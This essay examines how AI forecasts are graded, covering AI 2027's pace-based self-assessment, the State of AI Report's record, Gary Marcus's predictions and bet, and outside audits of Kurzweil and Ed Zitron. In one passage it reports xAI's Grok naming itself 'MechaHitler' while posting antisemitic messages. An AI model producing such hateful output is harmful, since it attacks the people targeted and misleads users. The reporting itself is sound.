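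When a benchmark is nearly solved, forecasters have little room to underestimate the score. A forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low, but it can be far too high. A survey of nearly solved benchmarks would probably make forecasters look too optimistic about AI, and a survey of new ones would probably make them look too pessimistic, even if the same people answered both. Metaculus warned that a good record across all its AI questions doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular one, such as when AGI will arrive.

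## What do forecasters find when they grade their own predictions?

When Metaculus reviewed its own AI forecasts, it had fixed questions and stated probabilities. Most people who publish predictions about AI have neither, so if they grade themselves, they have to decide, after seeing what happened, how close counts as right and how much each prediction matters. Some still publish their grades, with enough detail for readers to dispute them.

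### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The authors said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

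AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how fast real events were progressing relative to the scenario's timeline, since a scenario this detailed shouldn't be expected to come true line by line. A "pace of progress" of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

The market value of the leading company is a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared. In the story the leader is worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI got there in October. Counting from the start of April to the end of each month, the story needed three months and the world needed seven:

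pace = 3 / 7 ≈ 0.43

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, later gave 44% for this item in a discussion at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI. Counting to the start of each month would give 2/6, or 33%, so the second digit is not meaningful. Revenue did better, with OpenAI's annualised revenue reaching about $20 billion, against $18 billion in the scenario. Lifland put the average for revenue and valuation at 80%, which implies about 116% for revenue alone.

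The authors were most surprised by SWE-bench Verified, the software test on which AI Digest's respondents were also too optimistic. They had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. But Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 80.2% when it could try each problem several times and submit its best answer. A grader who accepted that score would conclude that nearly two thirds of the expected gain had happened.

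### Why the headline is 65%

The group estimated that progress on the numerical predictions ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The average over the 15 individual predictions is higher, at 75%, and the median is 84%. The group averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. This method gives less weight to computing power, which mostly grew on schedule and accounts for seven of the 15 predictions.

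Some made-up numbers show how this works. If the seven compute predictions averaged 1.0, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 to produce an overall mean of 0.75. With five equally weighted categories, compute would count for a fifth of the total instead of nearly half, and the result would be about

0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.53 ≈ 0.62

The group argues that compute should count for less because its main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and it can track capabilities directly. It seems right that seven predictions about chips and data centres shouldn't outweigh everything else, and a footnote gives the alternative figures. But the weighting would have been more convincing if the group had announced it in April 2025 instead of explaining it alongside the results. The choice made the scenario look less accurate, but it also fit the group's own views,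 since during 2025 it had moved its forecasts to later dates.

AI 2027 has two grades for its forecast of METR's 80% time horizon, a measure of how long a software task AI can complete, because the graph shared with readers contained an error. The forecasters' 2025 model produced many possible trajectories, and they think the fair comparison is with a central one among those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does. The time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of that trajectory. The erroneous graph showed a faster rise, and the time horizon moved at only 0.66 times that pace.

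The corrected curve is better for estimating when AI will automate coding, because a drawing error isn't evidence about AI. The 0.66 figure is better for grading the public prediction, because it reflects the graph readers saw. The same problem could arise in grading 2026. For the end of that year, the old model's central trajectory implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, while a trajectory from the group's newer model, adjusted to match the same story, implies about a year. The group should say which one counts before it grades 2026, because they differ by a factor of roughly 17.

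The lowest grade that critics singled out was 17%, for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. Second Thoughts called uplift the most important part of the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that the grade was harsh. After the scenario appeared, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, so the authors lowered their estimate of uplift for early 2025. They thought uplift had since grown about as much as they expected, but from a lower starting point.

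Suppose the authors had believed that uplift was 1.3 in April 2025 and would reach 1.5 by December, and now believe that it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. There was no progress relative to their original April estimate, but relative to the revised one, uplift rose by exactly the 0.2 they predicted. Both descriptions are accurate, but both compare the authors' own estimates rather than direct measurements.

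The multiplier also turns into a date. If the story puts an event at date *D*, and the world moves at a constant pace *m* from the start of April 2025, then

expected date = 2025.25 + (*D* − 2025.25) / *m*

In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 0.65 times that pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which shifted the estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

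### Grades for the story itself

The AI Futures Project also commented on the claims in the text that had no numbers, and judged most of them to be on pace.

| What the scenario described for 2025 | The authors' verdict |
|---|---|
| AI "personal assistants" that struggle to find users | Seems correct |
| Coding agents that work like employees and take instructions through Slack or Teams | Right in spirit, but little use of Slack or Teams |
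| Agents that impress in theory but often bungle tasks | Broadly accurate |
| A leading company three to nine months ahead | Closer race, with a lead of zero to two months |
| Models that could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons | Seems on track |
| A written specification of how a model should behave | True, but already true in April 2025 |
| No more unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24 | Unclear |

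The authors admit that the written specification was an easy one. It shouldn't count as a prediction, and including it makes the claim that "most are on pace" look stronger than it is. The verdict on coding agents is more debatable. Someone who had bet on the detail about Slack and Teams would have lost, but most readers would probably forgive the error because the sentence was about agents becoming more independent.

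The last row concerns "MechaHitler", a name that xAI's chatbot Grok gave itself in July 2025 while posting antisemitic messages. A footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and Grok's behaviour was only partly provoked. Without that footnote, the verdict would surely have been a miss. The authors wrote the footnote in advance, so they can fairly rely on it, but they were right not to claim a hit.

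Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised other objections. One asked how the project could grade the size of OpenBrain's lead without saying which real company was ahead. Another objected to the verdict on bioweapons, which relied on OpenAI and Anthropic having raised their own danger levels. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stricter safeguards, and the studies behind these decisions mostly tested help for beginners. Giving someone who had no chance of success a small one isn't the same as giving a terrorist substantial help. The objection is a good one because the companies were acting as a precaution, while the scenario's claim was about what models can do.

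A third reader worked out from the authors' graph that Agent-1, the story's model for late 2025, should have an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month. No real model was close to that. The authors still graded the claims about Agent-1 mostly correct, probably because they graded each sentence separately. A real model can easily satisfy a sentence such as "it's good at many things but great at helping with AI research" if the grader forgets how capable Agent-1 was supposed to be.

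Some claims in the AI 2027 story can't be graded. A reader discussing *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the LessWrong forum pointed out that nobody has a way to measure whether a model is aligned, so a claim that it is aligned can only be shown false after something goes wrong.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a more favorable check from that autumn, put progress about a month behind the scenario and described the delay as "weeks, not months". But taking five months to make the progress expected in the four from April to August means a pace of about 80%, which is closer to the authors' later figures than the two descriptions suggest.

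### The grade changes during 2026

The forecasters soon moved their own dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. They also stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Dropping old items makes sense when estimating the current pace, but a track record should keep them because a prediction that failed in 2025 remains a failure. Since the set of graded predictions changed, the rise from 65% doesn't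 reliably measure how much AI sped up.

In its August update, the AI Futures Project called public salience, a survey measure of how much people care about AI, its biggest numerical error. The survey showed no increase, although the forecasters felt that AI had obviously become more prominent and wondered whether they should have chosen another measure. They may be right, but they kept the bad grade, as forecasters should when a resolution source contradicts their impression. They also marked most of the section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", as a miss, because the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story. Their estimate that Chinese models would trail by about six months held up well, as the measured gap was about seven.

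In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if this is correct, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. In February the closest equivalent, uplift, had been one of the scenario's worst results. METR's estimate is still very uncertain, since the group would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

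This fits poorly with the multiplier, which assumes that progress continues at the same steady pace as in the past. In August, even the authors' most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. They had carefully graded their own predictions three months earlier, but that had not prepared them for it. They all now expect AI to outperform human AI researchers at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

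### A tracker with 53 predictions

Someone outside the project has graded the same scenario in more detail. The maker of *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), who works on companies' use of AI in Hamburg, divided it into 53 predictions. AI agents gather evidence every week, and the maker approves each change of status. By April 2026 the count was:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
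| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker lists 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the nine that nobody can test yet raises this to 61%, and leaving out the "emerging" ones too raises it to 87%. A critic could answer that only the 14 confirmed predictions, or 26%, have come true. All four percentages come from the same table, so any one of them quoted alone reflects the quoter's choice of what to count more than the accuracy of AI 2027.

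The tracker's maker mainly found that risks have arrived before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws by itself, about a year before the equivalent point in the story. But finding security flaws is itself a capability, so a simpler reading is that the authors underestimated hacking and overestimated some other skills, and that the tracker classifies hacking as a risk.

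The tracker's maker has no connection with the authors but uses the authors' own grades as one of the reference points, so the tracker isn't independent evidence. The maker also hopes to create a sense of urgency about AI safety, and so isn't a neutral party.

### The State of AI Report's record

The *State of AI Report*, Nathan Benaich's annual review, has a longer record and simpler rules. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. In the next edition, Benaich's team grades each one as a hit, partial or miss and briefly explains the verdict. The team promises never to edit the original wording or quietly change a verdict. It has graded 69 forecasts made since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026).

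Counting only hits gives 33/69, or 48%. Counting each partial as half a hit gives 39.5/69, or 57%.

| Year of forecast | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
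| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |

The ten forecasts from 2025 did badly. If partly correct predictions get half credit, the 2025 set scores slightly better than the 2018 set, but if they get none, it is the worst set by a wide margin. Five of the ten were graded partly correct, compared with eight of the previous 59. At the earlier rate, the chance of five or more in a set of ten would be under 1%. The team may have written more complicated predictions that year or graded them more generously. Only two of the ten were graded correct, and one of those verdicts, on the Chinese model Kimi K3, is debatable.

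A partial is a forecast that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as by predicting the right event at the wrong size or the right trend through the wrong company. A forecasting platform would resolve every partial as No. The definition is also hard to apply consistently. Among its misses, the team discusses its forecast about Apple and on-device AI, which it calls the cleanest example of the right trend with the wrong protagonist. That description is almost word for word its definition of a partial. The team advises readers to be suspicious of partials.

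The State of AI Report is much stricter about time than the AI 2027 method. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This had not happened a year later, so the prediction was a miss, and it is still a miss even though chips were central to American export controls by 2022. The AI 2027 method would have treated the same forecast as correct, with events moving more slowly than predicted. A strict deadline is useful to readers who need to act within the year. Grading by pace helps those who want to know where things are heading, but it can excuse almost any forecast of an event that eventually happens.

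The team defends a hit rate near 50% by arguing that it picks bold forecasts. Most of them concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but tell readers little. This argument is fair, but it would be stronger with probabilities. Getting 33 hits out of 69 would be superb if the events had a 20% chance on average, since luck alone would give about 14, but slightly worse than luck if they had a 50% chance. Nobody recorded the odds at the time, so readers can't check how bold the forecasts were.

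The breakdown by subject is less informative than it looks. Forecasts about industry scored 75% with half credit, and those about geopolitics and investment scored 38% each. The team concludes that it understands technology better than it understands dealmakers and governments, but the two weak categories contain only four forecasts each, and forecasts about policy, which also depend on governments, scored 67%.

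*AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) makes nine forecasts, some of which will be easier to grade than others. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents, which anyone could check by reading the rule. Another is that an agent will learn enough from a month of working for customers to fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, while the underlying model stays the same. This forecast doesn't specify the agent, the tasks or who would measure the failures, so an AI company could probably satisfy it by reporting such a result in a blog post.

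### Gary Marcus's yearly lists

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of today's AI, publishes predictions at the start of the year and reviews his previous ones. His list for 2025 has 25 predictions, 17 made with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. These labels let readers check whether the high-confidence predictions come true more often than the others. Readers still can't calculate a Brier score, because "high" might mean 80% or 99%. If it means 95%, about one of the 17 should fail.

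Thirteen of Marcus's 25 predictions are that something will "continue", including hallucinations, reasoning errors, copyright lawsuits and weak American regulation. Forecasts like these are usually right over a single year, whatever the subject. But Marcus was answering people who predicted dramatic change. He set his list against Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus was right on that point. He was also right, by a wide margin, that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. The layoffs that American employers blamed on AI that year came to about 0.03% of the labour force.

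Marcus's medium-confidence predictions are more revealing. He thought 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October. He also predicted that no company would have a lasting technical advantage and that models would converge. At least for American companies, this was a better forecast than AI 2027's, which predicted a lead of three to nine months. But he extended his prediction to China and Europe, and Chinese models were still about seven months behind in 2026. He also predicted that neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, would become "much more prominent", which nobody can grade without a measure of prominence.

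The hardest entry to grade is one of Marcus's two low-confidence predictions, that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, but Marcus had defined the phrase as a huge leap in every area, as judged by community consensus, so the model's name isn't enough to prove him wrong. His admirers will say that GPT-5 was a modest improvement, and his critics will point to everything it could do that GPT-4 couldn't, but neither group can prove what the consensus was.

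Marcus was fairly generous to himself when he reviewed 2024. He called seven core predictions "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3, which was announced in December but not released. One of the seven was that companies would be slow to adopt AI. His evidence was that adoption had been more limited than "most people expected", but readers can't check what most people expected. He had also predicted that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment. He conceded that this was overstated but suggested that it perhaps deserved partial credit.

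He also admitted two mistakes. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round, let alone at a valuation of more than $150 billion. He also said the effects of AI-generated misinformation had so far been smaller than he had feared. A critic could have found both mistakes, but his admission settles the matter faster.

### What self-grading is good for

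Marcus and the AI 2027 team disagree about almost all the important questions in AI, yet each found that most of their own predictions had held up. They can both be right because many of their predictions for 2025 were the same. Marcus expected agents to be "endlessly hyped" but unreliable, and AI 2027 described agents that were impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. Neither expected AGI that year. Only the few predictions on which they disagreed can show who forecast better. Of these, AI 2027 was closer on valuations, and Marcus was closer on the size of the leader's advantage.

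Forecasters sometimes grade themselves too harshly. Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast METR's time horizons too low, also predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but when she checked it properly for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the result was more ambiguous. Forecasters may be too quick to mark a particular prediction wrong when events in general have surprised them, or right when they feel vindicated.

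Authors have one advantage over outside graders because they know how they arrived at a forecast. No outsider could have explained that the AI 2027 graph showed the wrong curve, or that the poor grade for uplift came mostly from a mistaken starting point. This knowledge helps authors improve their next forecast, but it is a bad basis for a score because it lets them excuse each miss with reasons outsiders can't check.

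The most useful thing a self-grader can publish is therefore a list of predictions with the original wording, evidence and verdict for each, rather than a percentage. Readers can then remove the easy predictions, count partials as misses and choose other weights. The State of AI Report and AI 2027 both provide such a list. Marcus's reviews are harder to regrade because he often gives one general verdict on several claims.

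### A bet with terms fixed in advance

At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide who wins.

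This removes most of a self-grader's freedom. Marcus can't decide later that some tasks matter more than others, and Brundage gets no partial credit for seven out of ten. The stakes also imply a probability, because someone who risks $20,000 to win $2,000 needs a 20/22, or 91%, chance of winning to break even. Brundage may have had other reasons to bet, such as publicity or liking the charities, but the odds he accepted show his confidence much more clearly than words like "high" or "may".

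In early 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed an 83% chance for Marcus and 17% for Brundage, from 54 forecasters. Brundage's odds were low because the bet combined a high threshold with an early deadline. Forecasters were confident about the individual tasks. On related questions, they gave 99% to AI reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030, and 90% to AI converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

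The bet has about 13 months to go. Those forecasts are nearly two years old and are a poor guide to Brundage's chances now. For instance, AI can already translate some research-level proofs into Lean, although the bet's standard of "arbitrary" proofs is stricter. The tasks also include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human involvement. If the judges reject both, Brundage needs AI to complete all of the other eight tasks, including a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The judges may then have to decide whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as a scientific discovery, and how much human help the bet allows.

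## How have outsiders graded commentators on AI?

Marcus and Brundage agreed on the terms of their bet before either could know the result. Most commentators on AI never agree on terms in advance or keep a log of their predictions. They scatter their forecasts through newsletters, talks and podcasts, among jokes, insults and descriptions of the present, so an outsider auditing a commentator has to find the forecasts before grading them.

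### The choices an auditor makes

| Step | What the auditor has to decide |
|---|---|
| Collect | Which books, posts and talks to search, and over what period |
| Extract | Which sentences are predictions, and whether a repeated claim counts once or every time |
| Interpret | What the speaker meant, by when, and how sure they were |
| Discard | Which claims are too vague, too obvious or too distant to grade |
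| Grade | What evidence to use, on what date, and whether near misses earn credit |
| Summarise | Whether to report a hit rate, a score or a list, and how to weight the items |

These decisions can matter more than the facts. Suppose an imaginary AI sceptic has 100 statements on record. Fifty are the same correct complaint that chatbots make things up. Ten are near-certain predictions, such as that somebody will sue an AI company. Ten are undated predictions that a particular AI company will collapse, and none has come true so far. The other 30 are predictions that AI won't manage something by a given date, and six came true.

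| Auditor's rule | Right | Graded | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade every statement with a known answer | 66 | 90 | 73% |
| Also drop the near-certainties | 56 | 80 | 70% |
| Also count the repeated complaint once | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| Also mark the undated collapses as wrong | 7 | 41 | 17% |

An admirer could publish the top row and a critic the bottom one without disagreeing about a single fact.

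The natural test of an audit is to give a second person the same material and see whether they pick the same claims and reach the same verdicts. Simple agreement is a flattering measure when most verdicts go one way. Two graders who each marked 90% of claims as wrong at random would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

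If these two graders agreed on 91% of claims, κ would be 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Even graders who agree on everything can produce an unfair summary if it ignores how hard the predictions were, counts one claim fifty times or reflects an opinion about AI that they share.

### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted for decades that technology will improve at an accelerating rate, claims that 86% of his predictions were accurate. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis has repeated the figure, which comes from 147 predictions, 115 of them correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning that they were off by a year or two. In 2022 the programmer and blogger Dan Luu found an archived copy, from the right date, of the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, and graded the predictions as 7% accurate.

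If both figures describe the same list, the two gradings must differ on at least 79% of the items. Ordinary carelessness doesn't produce a gap that large. Counting near misses as correct accounts for only eight points of it, since 115 out of 147 is still 78%. The rest must come from how each grader read the predictions and what they accepted as evidence.

Luu accuses Kurzweil of "rounding up", citing a 2001 essay in which Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human lifespans every year. Kurzweil predicted that it would be adding more than a year within ten years, at which point a person's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The threshold was not reached in 2011, and by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. It would be lenient to give him credit because people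 do live longer and the trend was right, since he had predicted a specific threshold.

Luu's figure is more believable because he published his grading in detail and had no record of his own to defend. It is still one person's judgment, and a second strict grader might well arrive at 15% or 20%, though it is hard to see how one would get near 86%.

Luu's wider conclusions are less well supported. He took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia so that he couldn't pick easy targets, and all of them did badly. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%, while several others had been too vague, or had looked too far ahead, to receive a score. For contrast, he chose some good forecasters from memory. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Luu concluded that accurate forecasters know their subject deeply and learn from their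 mistakes. He admits that choosing from memory introduces biases. One serious bias is that people come to mind as good forecasters because they turned out to be right, and some of them will have been lucky.

The percentages also don't account for how hard the predictions were. Luu explains that Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash predictions and keeps his own very conservative, so his 100% doesn't make him twice as good a predictor as Yegge.

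In another audit that year, Arb Research, a small research consultancy, graded predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It rated how hard each prediction had been to make as well as whether it came true. Holden Karnofsky, for whom Arb did the work, concluded that the track record of futurists seemed fine. Luu concluded nearly the opposite. Both could be right about the people they studied, but neither group is much evidence about futurists in general. Difficulty ratings improve on a bare hit rate, but they need a second grader even more than the verdicts do, because events tend to look predictable once they have happened.

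### Ed Zitron and the end of AI progress

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and is one of the most widely quoted AI sceptics. His newsletter has more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a Wired profile excerpted in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). He argues that AI has little use, it has stopped improving and the companies selling it can't survive.

Luu reviewed Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). For the futurists, Luu had read whole books and usually stopped when an author began to repeat himself. He says Zitron repeats himself so much that this rule would have ended the review almost at once. Instead, he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He thought ChatGPT had misread some posts, generally in ways that would have made the predictions false,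 so his corrections mostly helped Zitron. Readers can't see which predictions ChatGPT left out, and another model, or the same model on another day, might have produced a different list.

Luu then removed unfalsifiable claims and claims that were almost certain to be true. One of these was Zitron's statement that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user on r/accelerate, a forum for enthusiasts of fast AI progress, had already listed it as a failed prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original post and found that the sentence also allowed for OpenAI raising more money. OpenAI did raise the money, so Zitron was right. But anyone could have made the same prediction with 99.9% confidence, because the company's own projections showed costs above revenue, and a company in that position has to find money or close.

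Luu argues that a correct, near-certain prediction adds practically nothing to a Brier score. It adds little to the total penalty, but it can lower the average. Ten wrong predictions made at 99% confidence average 0.98, and adding ten correct near-certain ones cuts the average to 0.49. Luu seems to recognise this when he imagines a forecaster hiding failures behind an unlimited supply of safe predictions. He was right to exclude such predictions, but all of them would have counted in Zitron's favour, so the result should be reported with the number excluded.

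Here are four of the claims that Luu judged wrong:

| Zitron's claim | What happened | What a second grader might question |
|---|---|---|
| Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of the year was absurd | Gemini reached 750 million | Very little |
| Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, had no realistic buyer | It sold for $60 billion | Luu also reads this as implying that it wouldn't fetch even $10 billion |
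| Meta was "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 | "Dying" has no deadline |
| AI's tendency to make things up was as low as it would go, which capped performance at 2024 levels | Models improved a great deal | How much improvement refutes a cap |

Zitron's claim that Meta is dying shows how hard it is to apply a discard rule consistently. Luu left out a prediction that some company would have to add subscriptions, because it had no end date and so could never be proved wrong. He acknowledges that a company can also be dying for a very long time, but replies that Zitron was describing the present, in which Meta, Google and Microsoft supposedly no longer knew how to grow and were pushing AI on users out of desperation. Alphabet's revenue rose by 15% in 2025 and Microsoft's by 17%, so the description was wrong. Luu's reply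 is convincing, but he also says that he didn't try to catalogue Zitron's false statements about the present. By his own rules, the claim probably belongs outside the count, as an illustration of poor reasoning. Zitron's evidence was a fall in Facebook's users, which Luu traces to outside estimates from the web-tracking company Similarweb.

### Is an insult a probability?

Zitron doesn't give probabilities. He wrote that Google's target for Gemini was "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Luu treats language like this as the highest confidence that words can express, and puts the confidence of several of the failed predictions at "6 9s or above", meaning at least 99.9999%.

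Whether the auditor reads a claim's tone as 90% or 99.9999% matters little under the Brier score, but on the log score a wrong forecast gets −2.3 at 90% and −13.8 at 99.9999%, so the auditor's guess would decide the result. A writer who insults executives every week also probably isn't expressing a different degree of belief each time. It would be better to collect all of Zitron's claims with this kind of wording and count how many came true. If 30% did, readers should take "should have been fired" to mean about 30%, whatever Zitron had in mind. An auditor could do the same with claims by AI company executives that use "may" or "could".

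### Errors and replies

Luu says his review almost certainly contains several errors. Before publication, he asked ChatGPT and Claude to check the facts and fixed the minor mistakes that each found. A reader later pointed out that a prediction he had read as being about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. Luu changed the review and added that Zitron's wording was unclear. He says that reading many bad arguments in a row makes him careless, and he thinks good grading would take either someone with unusual endurance or a team of people who rate the claims independently.

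He says he works for neither an AI laboratory nor a supplier to one, owns AI shares mainly through index funds, and has criticised both people who expected too much of technology and people who expected too little of AI. He clearly can't stand Zitron's writing and calls much of it nonsense. His hostility doesn't affect facts such as how many people use Gemini, but it gives readers good reason to want a second opinion on the claims that needed interpretation.

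Zitron's defenders mostly didn't dispute the individual verdicts. Luu reports from reading online discussions that they usually said critics had ignored some other point, that Zitron had never made the claim, or that people who overpraise AI had also been wrong. That last complaint may be accurate, but it doesn't affect whether Zitron was right. Several defenders wrote to Luu and falsely claimed that he works for Nvidia. Others said AI models hadn't improved since 2023 or 2024.

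Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, and he said he had learned a lot in two years, according to *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026). Luu found wrong predictions up to November 2025, after which most new ones either couldn't fail or hadn't yet come due. By then Zitron had written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time". In the Vanity Fair interview he said that large language models were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry "when you remove all of the insane financialization". OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had together reached that level of annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but an auditor would have to discard the claim because nobody can say how much of that revenue would remain without the financialization.

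Other people have reviewed the same writing, which allows a rough version of the second-grader test. The Hacker News user simianwords posted a selection of Zitron's statements from 2024, including one that he saw no sign of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, doing significantly more than it already did. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* compares his articles from March 2024 and April 2026 and singles out his insistence that generative AI wouldn't get much better. Luu also chose claims of this kind. So at least three critics independently regard the end of AI progress as Zitron's central prediction, and all of them mark it as wrong.

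They are all critics, however, and the replies to simianwords show where a friendlier grader would differ. Zitron had said that waiting a year wouldn't "truly" fix AI video. simianwords compared videos from then and now and called the prediction a failure. A defender replied that by "fixed" Zitron meant a business that justifies its costs, and pointed out that OpenAI had closed its video product, Sora. Another argued that Zitron was right to say AI could improve only in a "linear fashion", because scores on most benchmarks rise in a straight line. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, so the verdict depends on the measure. The reinterpretation of "fixed" seems a stretch, but a neutral grader might well leave both claims ungraded.

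### 2,218 claims by Gary Marcus

Marcus publishes yearly lists of predictions, but most of what he has said about AI is in his newsletter. In March 2026, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, introduced a dataset of 2,218 claims from the 474 newsletter posts Marcus had published since May 2022. Language models extracted the claims and graded them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026, and no human checked the grades.

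In a Hacker News thread preserved on frontpage, davegoldblatt explained that Claude judged each of Marcus's 2,218 claims. As a more cautious cross-check, ChatGPT separately grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents from AI companies. Each entry in the dataset records the claim's type (such as "descriptive" or "causal"), its target (such as Tesla's marketing), any deadline, and a status such as "supported". The results differ a lot by subject. 57% of the 120 claims about hallucinations (a model's confident inventions) were supported, while 41% of the 63 claims that AI is a financial bubble were contradicted. Marcus did best on specific technical faults, such as security weaknesses, and worst on the idea that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, is "hitting a wall", which he repeated more often as the evidence against it grew.

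The overall finding that Marcus was more right than wrong covers only claims with checkable evidence, and many of those aren't forecasts. Readers who opened the files found that some entries marked "supported" were opinions or truisms, including one that said a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Luu would have excluded most of these. One reader said that Marcus was becoming more accurate every year. Another replied that he had learned to criticise AI only where everyone already agreed with him, and to keep his larger predictions too vague to be proven wrong. Both can be true, and readers can't distinguish between these explanations using a hit rate that ignores how difficult the predictions were.

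Another reader suggested tracing how claims support one another, and giving less credit for a true claim used to support a false one. "Chatbots make things up" is true, but it has done little to support Marcus's argument when used as a premise for "so the whole approach has failed". This would be a valuable addition, but graders would have to reconstruct someone else's reasoning, and two graders would probably do so differently. A former fan pointed out that Marcus rarely mentions what AI does well. Such an omission can mislead readers, but grading a list of claims can't account for it because there is no sentence to grade.

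The most damaging objection was about evidence. A reader asked why Claude had marked a claim as supported when it said that names like "Autopilot" may cause deaths by misleading Tesla drivers. davegoldblatt replied that official investigations do support the claim, but conceded that the dataset shows only that "Claude said so". He accepted that the dataset was closer to a first draft than a final verdict. When he invited readers to report mistakes, one refused, saying that davegoldblatt should have done the checking himself.

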